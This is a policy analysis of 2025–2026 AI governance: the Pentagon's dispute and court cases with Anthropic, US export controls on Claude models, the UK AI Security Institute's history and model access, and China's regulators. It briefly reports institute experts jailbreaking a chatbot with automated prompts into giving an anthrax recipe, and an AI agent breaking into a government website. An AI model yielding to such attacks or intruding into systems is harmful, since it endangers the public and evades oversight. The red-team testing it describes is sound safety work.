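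In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to other developers in a memorandum that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. The memorandum may be the most important document in the dispute, because it applied to every developer that wanted military business and needed only Hegseth's signature.

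Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seems to. The same is partly true of weapons, because the department writes its own directive on autonomy. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military AI, ordered a review of that directive to account for newer systems, according to Horizon.

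The department replied that officials who answer to the president, and not a supplier, decide how the armed forces fight. Michael later declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, a general would understandably object. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

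### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

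Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

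Civilian ministries acted on the president's post within days, several within hours. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. On March 2, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of the company's products. Five weeks later, he summoned the banks to discuss Mythos.

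After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth relied on it when he signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
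|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the label covers | Purchases for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | The Pentagon's information systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
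| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Neither law let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other business. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported this part of his order and stopped defending it. An aircraft manufacturer might have to keep Claude out of its work on a fighter, but could still use it for unrelated work such as planning the staff canteen. The power also applied only to the department, and Anthropic's products are not barred from the federal government as a whole, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) pointed out after the September ruling.

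Lin had already suspended the measures in March. Both her preliminary injunction (Lin, 2026) and her final ruling left the department free to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

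The government's reasons changed as the case went on. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk of tampering in future versions. By the summer the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand.

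The department conceded little, and Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The label under the 2018 law was still in force because the appeals court had refused to suspend it in April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

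Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why. He reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court also found that the department had skipped procedures the law requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it found that Anthropic had lost the business by refusing a contract term.

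Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of the choice contractors now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

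The majority reasonably argued that developers cannot fully predict when a trained model will refuse a request, and that a refusal in the middle of an operation could kill people. But there was little evidence that Claude Gov would refuse in this way. Katsas cited Claude's refusals of requests from government users. These were probably the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over an overseas operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei then confirmed to the department that the company had no objection.

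The ruling could affect the other leading developers as well as Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If refusal training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the label to any of them and exclude them for ordinary safety work. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument when it asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

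On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case, arguing that it raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Contractors don't have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

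### Whether military purchasing shapes the industry

Horizon calls the department a major player in AI policy, partly because it is the dominant buyer of military technology. The department does not dominate the market for AI models, however. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company told Lin's court that the measures as a whole could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That implies expected revenue of at least $2 billion, so the agreement accounted for no more than about five per cent of it, and probably much less.

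Most of the loss Anthropic feared would have come from other companies. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic supplied these figures as a litigant and had reason to make the damage look large. The government's lawyers replied that the company's valuation had risen, although Lin thought this was because her injunction had stopped the measures.

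If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, the Pentagon influenced the company less through its own spending than through other firms' fear of losing military contracts. That fear depended heavily on Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, the part of his order that had no legal basis. The label that remains in force is much narrower than the ban. If the Pentagon had kept within its powers, it would probably have hurt Anthropic's reputation more than its sales.

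Purchasing had a clearer effect on what developers sell to the armed forces. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Anthropic had given up most of its own military restrictions before it refused to go further. None of this required any developer to change the model it sells to the public.

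Military purchasing may also have a slower effect, through safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military standards, such as the one in which the Pentagon defines how much risk is acceptable in its equipment, can set precedents for civilian systems, and vice versa. They fear that a rush to adopt AI will weaken both military and civilian standards. Purchasing could also strengthen them. For example, a Senate bill would address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

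The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly starting to use the model. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. Because the government wanted Mythos and provided only a small share of Anthropic's revenue, it had less bargaining power than one might expect from the size of the American defence budget.

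### How the Bureau of Industry and Security controls chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Its work on AI has mostly concerned advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau publishes technical thresholds for features such as a chip's processing power, and a company needs a licence to export a chip above the threshold to certain countries. The bureau can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that have to cross a border, although smugglers do get some through.

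The bureau's hybrid character shows in its licensing process. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review applications and object to them, and unresolved disagreements go up through a series of committees and finally to the president. The Pentagon therefore has a say in decisions issued in a civilian ministry's name.

The bureau can also act more quickly than by publishing a rule: it can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, notifying it that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received one about sales to China in August 2022, roughly six weeks before the bureau published general rules on advanced chips.

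### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used such a letter to restrict two Anthropic models that were only days old: Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the restriction extended to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

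The order concerned foreign access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its American users from its foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American companies and British users.

The order's legal basis was less certain than its effect. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains the reference to employees. But someone who uses Claude over the internet sends text to a data centre and gets text back, without ever receiving a copy of the model. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to this kind of access, and HSF Kramer (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government did not publish the directive when it issued it, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related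 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's account that it cited "national security authorities". Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

It is harder to establish who pressed for the measure. Lutnick signed the letter, SiliconANGLE attributes the decision to the White House, and Horizon describes the bureau as having only a supporting role. Together these suggest that the decision came from above the bureau. The NSA seems an unlikely instigator, since the order cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5. We can only guess whether the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic played any part, although the company's poor relations with the administration can't have helped its case.

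The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. The episode still set a precedent, and Horizon notes that regular use of this power would extend the bureau's remit from hardware to the models themselves.

### What purchasing and licensing gave each agency

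Military purchasing and export controls both let one department write policy almost alone. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" rule in an internal memorandum, and Commerce imposed the June restriction in a letter to one company. By comparison, White House offices and several agencies bargained for weeks over Executive Order 14409.

Commerce had stronger legal power than the Pentagon. Its letter took two products off the market worldwide the day it arrived, whereas Hegseth's label could lawfully affect only the military's own business. Trump's post extended the Pentagon's dispute to the civilian ministries, which neither procurement law allowed Hegseth to do. Agencies obeyed within hours, but it was months before Lin held that the resulting orders at the Treasury, the State Department and seven other agencies, including the Pentagon, were unlawful.

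The Pentagon has far more money than the Commerce Department, but this mattered less than one would expect. The Pentagon's direct contract was a small part of Anthropic's revenue, and a licence requirement costs the government very little to impose.

Anthropic had the advantage before each delivery because only it could supply the next version of Claude Gov. Once the model was on the Pentagon's systems, the advantage passed to the Pentagon, which knew how the military was using the model when Anthropic did not.

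The definitions of risk had little to do with catastrophe. The Pentagon saw the danger as a supplier whose model might refuse an order, while Commerce, in its letter, saw it as foreign access. Amodei worried that an unreliable model might kill the wrong people. Hegseth called that concern understandable, but his contract rule did not accommodate it.

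## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

Most frontier developers are American companies, so the British government has to ask them for access when it wants to know what a new model can do. It does this through the AI Security Institute, a government research body with more than 100 technical staff that has had four names and two parent departments since 2023. This arrangement worked well for a long time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. By September, the White House was asking American developers not to share their new models with the institute.

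### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created in early 2023. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. National security officials were involved from the beginning. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists seven advisory board members, three of whom held security posts: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four included a family doctor and the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

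The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, called it the first state-backed body to work on advanced AI safety "for the public interest", according to SC Magazine UK. The institute was a hybrid, with a civilian research team and the head of an intelligence agency among its advisers.

Its staff are similarly mixed, coming from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to the AI Security Institute, its interim director in mid-2026 was Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. By September a new director, Henry de Zoete, had replaced Beaumont.

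The institute is best known for attacking models to test whether their safeguards hold. In one session in the spring of 2026, four of its experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. After such a test, the institute tells the developer its findings, and the developer tries to fix the flaw and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies probably cooperate in large part because they get this skilled testing from a body that cannot fine them.

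### What the new name changed

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He spoke about the change at the Munich Security Conference. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) presented it as hardly a change, saying the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focused on".

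The remit did change somewhat. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team would study crimes such as fraud and using AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, he justified the focus on the most serious risks by pointing to 18 months of clear growth in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from anywhere.

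The list of partners changed more. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported that the institute would now assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* said the institute would also draw on the expertise of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

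Kyle left the institute in the science ministry, gave it no legal powers and kept its access to models voluntary. Much of the research also continued. techUK (2025) noted that three months after the renaming, the institute was still studying harm from models' autonomous behaviour and AI's potential to disrupt society or manipulate opinion. In mid-2026 its research areas were much the same as a "safety" institute's would have been. They included alignment, which concerns whether AI systems behave as intended, and control, which concerns how to oversee systems that do not.

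The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the new direction. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. She warned that these models have security flaws and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She worried most that piecemeal checks "under the banner of security" would lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

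Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" in responsible AI development, which does not really answer her. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so the government was courting a company whose models it tested. But the institute breaks through the safeguards of every leading model, which suggests it doesn't simply approve whatever its partners send. Khlaaf's worry about military systems is harder to assess, because neither Dstl nor the institute would probably publish that work.

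### Burnham abolishes the science ministry

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day. *The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) points out that a British prime minister can do this easily. In continental countries, where the law fixes the structure of ministries more firmly, a comparable change might take years.

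Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, with its own adviser, in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. He let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet and gave him a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

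The government's explanation was that the scale of AI's advances "requires a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quotes this from a statement by Angela Smith, the government's leader in the House of Lords.

Some security work moved the other way. The Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for risks to national security, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. *Machinery of Government* (Starmer, 2025) had announced the transfer of responsibility for the government's own cyber security from the Cabinet Office to the science ministry only in June 2025. That responsibility now moved again, to DCMS, whose other subjects include broadcasting and sport. These moves suggest that the aim was not to put AI under the security agencies.

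The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the ministry had just got through the disruption of being created and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also doubts that the Cabinet Office can push AI through the public sector, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to do something similar from there. According to Raconteur, Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

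Downing Street replied that spreading the ministry's work across departments would embed technology directly in economic policy. That is a reasonable argument for moving science to the business department, but it fits poorly with the decision to centralise AI. The think tank did welcome part of the reorganisation. In the Institute for Government's *Burnham’s OPMC creation follows IfG’s Commission on the Centre of Government recommendations*, Hannah White called the stronger prime minister's office "excellent news".

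It was also unclear who would run AI policy from day to day. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the journalist James Ball (2026) found that responsibility for AI was split among the business department, DCMS and the prime minister's new office, and he could not tell how much of it Narayan would oversee. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, left the government when his department was abolished, and by October he was chairing the AI Taskforce. At the end of November, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still listed the institute as part of the abolished department.

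### Washington blocks the models

In August, Narayan said Britain's access to frontier models before their release was "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States. That access lasted only as long as the companies and their own government allowed it.

Anthropic offered its next model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026). On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber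 Director.

An American official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The first reason has some merit, since a model that can find flaws in American networks is a risk in anyone else's hands until those flaws are repaired. But the institute had received Mythos Preview in April without any known harm, and its tests could help with the repairs. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy still allowed British testing before release, since de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that month that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it was released, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

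The timing was embarrassing because Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before the report and had spent the week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the news and said the two countries were working closely together.

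*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That count seems to start with Politico's report, but Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by then, so the real gap was probably longer. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits lobbying by Narayan for the return. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on October 12, Narayan (2026) described talks with the developers and the US government, some at the United Nations and some at a gathering that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He wrote that these talks had been to "retain" access, although the institute had plainly lost some. The only model he named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

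Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access and should rely on it less. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers and do more research on problems such as tracing what AI agents have done. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals would make the institute harder to ignore, but they wouldn't show ministers what an unreleased American model can do.

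### The measures of October 12

Narayan announced a package of measures on the same day. At a press conference he mentioned an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website, and said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's defences too. The Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and DCMS. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) gives more detail on ministers' responsibilities.

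| Measure | Who leads | Position on October 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of new frontier models | AI Security Institute | Under way |
| Use of frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | Cyber minister (DCMS), security minister and AI minister together | Extension of two pilots |
| Plans for serious incidents involving AI agents | DCMS, National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute | In development |
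| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No single lead announced | Under consideration |
| Defence against cyberattacks across government, including a National Cyber Action Plan | Security minister | Plan promised "soon" |
| Ways to verify developers' claims about their systems | No lead announced | To be explored |
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce under Vallance, reporting to the prime minister | Under way |

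The search for flaws was the most concrete measure. Two pilots had already used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. It also partly supports Dunlop's warning about coordination, because three ministers had to share the lead.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords, mattered more for companies. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. Those covered would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. Ministers were considering how to cover AI risks, including loss of control. Options included having organisations report near misses as well as incidents, and ensuring that someone investigates serious AI incidents and shares the lessons.

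Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, told IT Pro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also pointed out that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims. A hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its records, but the company whose agent did it might not. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, added that reporting duties achieve little unless someone is watching what agents do. The Australian breach, for example, had taken months to come to light.

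Narayan had given the government's answer before Polo spoke. In August he said that ministers would look at compulsory testing if it became the right way to protect the public, but that they should not be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The government's next step on the Bill came at the end of November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. It was an amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover government services, and it did not address developers. The hesitation is a little surprising, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both told a Commons committee in October that governments must set the rules.

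A law requiring tests before release would not by itself have ended the September block. Parliament could forbid the sale of an untested model in Britain, but the White House could still ask the developer not to hand it over, and the Commerce Department went further in June with its export order. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably give up the British market first. Such a law would be more useful against a developer that had Washington's permission to submit its model but preferred not to.

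### Security agencies or the prime minister

The renaming in 2025 seemed to shift the institute towards the security agencies. The move in 2026 was the larger change, and seemed to shift it towards the prime minister.

The security agencies were involved in the institute before "security" was added to its name. The director of GCHQ was advising it in 2023, when it was still a taskforce. The renaming brought new partners and a team on crime, but the institute stayed in a civilian ministry and continued to publish. In terms of securitisation theory, Kyle made a securitising move, but no exceptional measures followed.

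Burnham's changes altered who instructs the institute and brought it much closer to the prime minister, who can act on its findings. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs about a letter from the institute's directors on the danger that AI would soon improve itself without human involvement. He had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). By contrast, the White House had told the American testers to publish less. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

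There is a case for the other view, since most of the October measures concern cyberattacks and the National Cyber Security Centre is involved in several of them. GCHQ may also have influence that outsiders can't see, including on the Americans, with whom it has worked for decades. But the public accounts of how access returned mention ministers and developers, not the intelligence services.

This arrangement depends heavily on Burnham's interest in AI. Krasner's point that a president can move a task to another agency applies even more strongly in Britain, where Burnham abolished a ministry in a day. A successor who cared less about AI could move the institute again just as quickly. The institute's chair has already warned about how reorganisations affect staff.

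### The five signs in Britain

The centre of government drafts most of the policy. The Cabinet Office is responsible for the AI strategy, Vallance's taskforce reports to the prime minister, and Narayan issued the October statement through the Cabinet Office. The main exception is cyber security, where the security minister leads the action plan that the government has promised for December 9.

Hardly anyone in Britain has legal power over frontier models as such. The institute can neither require a company to submit a model nor block its release. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in August that it was monitoring the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but its powers concern personal data. The Bill would strengthen the rules for operators of essential services but leave developers largely unaffected.

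The institute is well staffed for its subject and has £66 million a year. GCHQ and the defence ministry are far larger, though outsiders cannot tell how many of their staff work on frontier AI.

The institute has access to the models when American companies and the White House permit it, while GCHQ has the secret intelligence about who might misuse them. Former intelligence officers on the institute's staff presumably help the two bodies understand each other.

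The prevailing definition of the risk has changed since the renaming, when Kyle spoke of weapons, hacking and crime. In the letter of November 2026, the institute's researchers said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Their definition prevailed because Burnham, the prime minister, adopted it. He read their conclusion out to the MPs and made human control of AI the first of his four principles for the G20.

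## China: the internet regulator, the economic ministries and state security

In China, a company that wants to offer an AI service to the public must register it and pass a government security review before launch, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs this system. American and British testers cannot require testing before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute has to ask developers for their models. But the CAC designed its tests mainly to stop models producing politically unacceptable content, and it began to look seriously at other dangers only in the past two years or so.

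### Who does what

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* is the fullest public guide to the agencies. Sheehan, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote it after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan calls parts of it informed speculation, because outsiders see very little of the bargaining among Chinese agencies. The table mostly follows this guide.

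| Body | What it does on AI | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; registers and tests models before launch | Regulator and Party office |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates the ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | Civilian ministry |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses, standards and certification; co-signs the CAC's rules | Civilian ministry |
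| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises on long-term strategy; funds research | Civilian ministry and Party office |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports | Civilian ministry |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads international diplomacy on AI | Civilian ministry |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police side of enforcement | Hybrid body |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers intelligence; takes part in testing related to software vulnerabilities | National security agency |
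| People's Liberation Army | Uses AI for military purposes; its part in wider policy is unknown | National security agency |

Communist Party commissions, committees of senior leaders, rank above the ministries and are the nearest Chinese equivalent to the White House staff or the Cabinet Office. The CAC is also the office of one of them, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The commissions give political direction and approval, and the bodies in the table write the detailed requirements. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, such as the "AI+" initiative of 2025.

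The NDRC, the economic planning agency, has the least visible role. Chinese leaders apparently told it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, but they never announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the arrangement works. In one account he heard, an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government. The NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, which is some indirect evidence for the role.

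China has no AI safety institute like Britain's. In 2024 its officials wanted to be invited to a new international network of such institutes, and agencies competed over which would own the Chinese one. They settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Sheehan was told is under the NDRC. He doubts that it has any power beyond its members' own. The industry ministry is also developing its own tests. In July 2026 one of its research centres began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark covering 31 risks, arguing that current frameworks were inadequate, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The CAC already had a well-known framework, so the project looks a little like competition with the CAC.

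### How the lead passed from the science ministry to the CAC

In 2017 the science ministry had the leading role in AI policy. It led the implementation of that year's national AI development plan, which it probably also wrote. Its expert committees then published non-binding ethical principles, some of which still influence the language of Chinese diplomacy. The binding rules for companies came from the CAC, which regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content.

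The CAC got this work largely because it already controlled what people could read online, and algorithms that choose or write content threatened that control. The problem therefore reached the CAC through an existing channel, much as Allison's model would predict.

Two changes in 2023 confirmed the shift. The Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and made the science ministry the commission's office, which focused the ministry on strategy and on technologies that China cannot yet make for itself. People there now call it "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office. The CAC's binding power also affected product launches that year. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several major products came out after the rules took effect in August, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

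The science ministry also lost influence over ethics reviews. It had led the early push to make them compulsory for sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry took the lead when the requirement became a regulation in 2025. The choice of delegates to AI summits is weaker evidence of the same shift. China sent a vice-minister of science to Bletchley Park in 2023 and a vice premier who oversees the industry ministry to Paris in 2025, but Sheehan offers other explanations, including a late invitation to the British summit.

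### Why the line between civilian and security is hard to draw

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Official translators have to choose between them, and depending on their choice, the same committee can sound like a group of engineers or a branch of the intelligence services.

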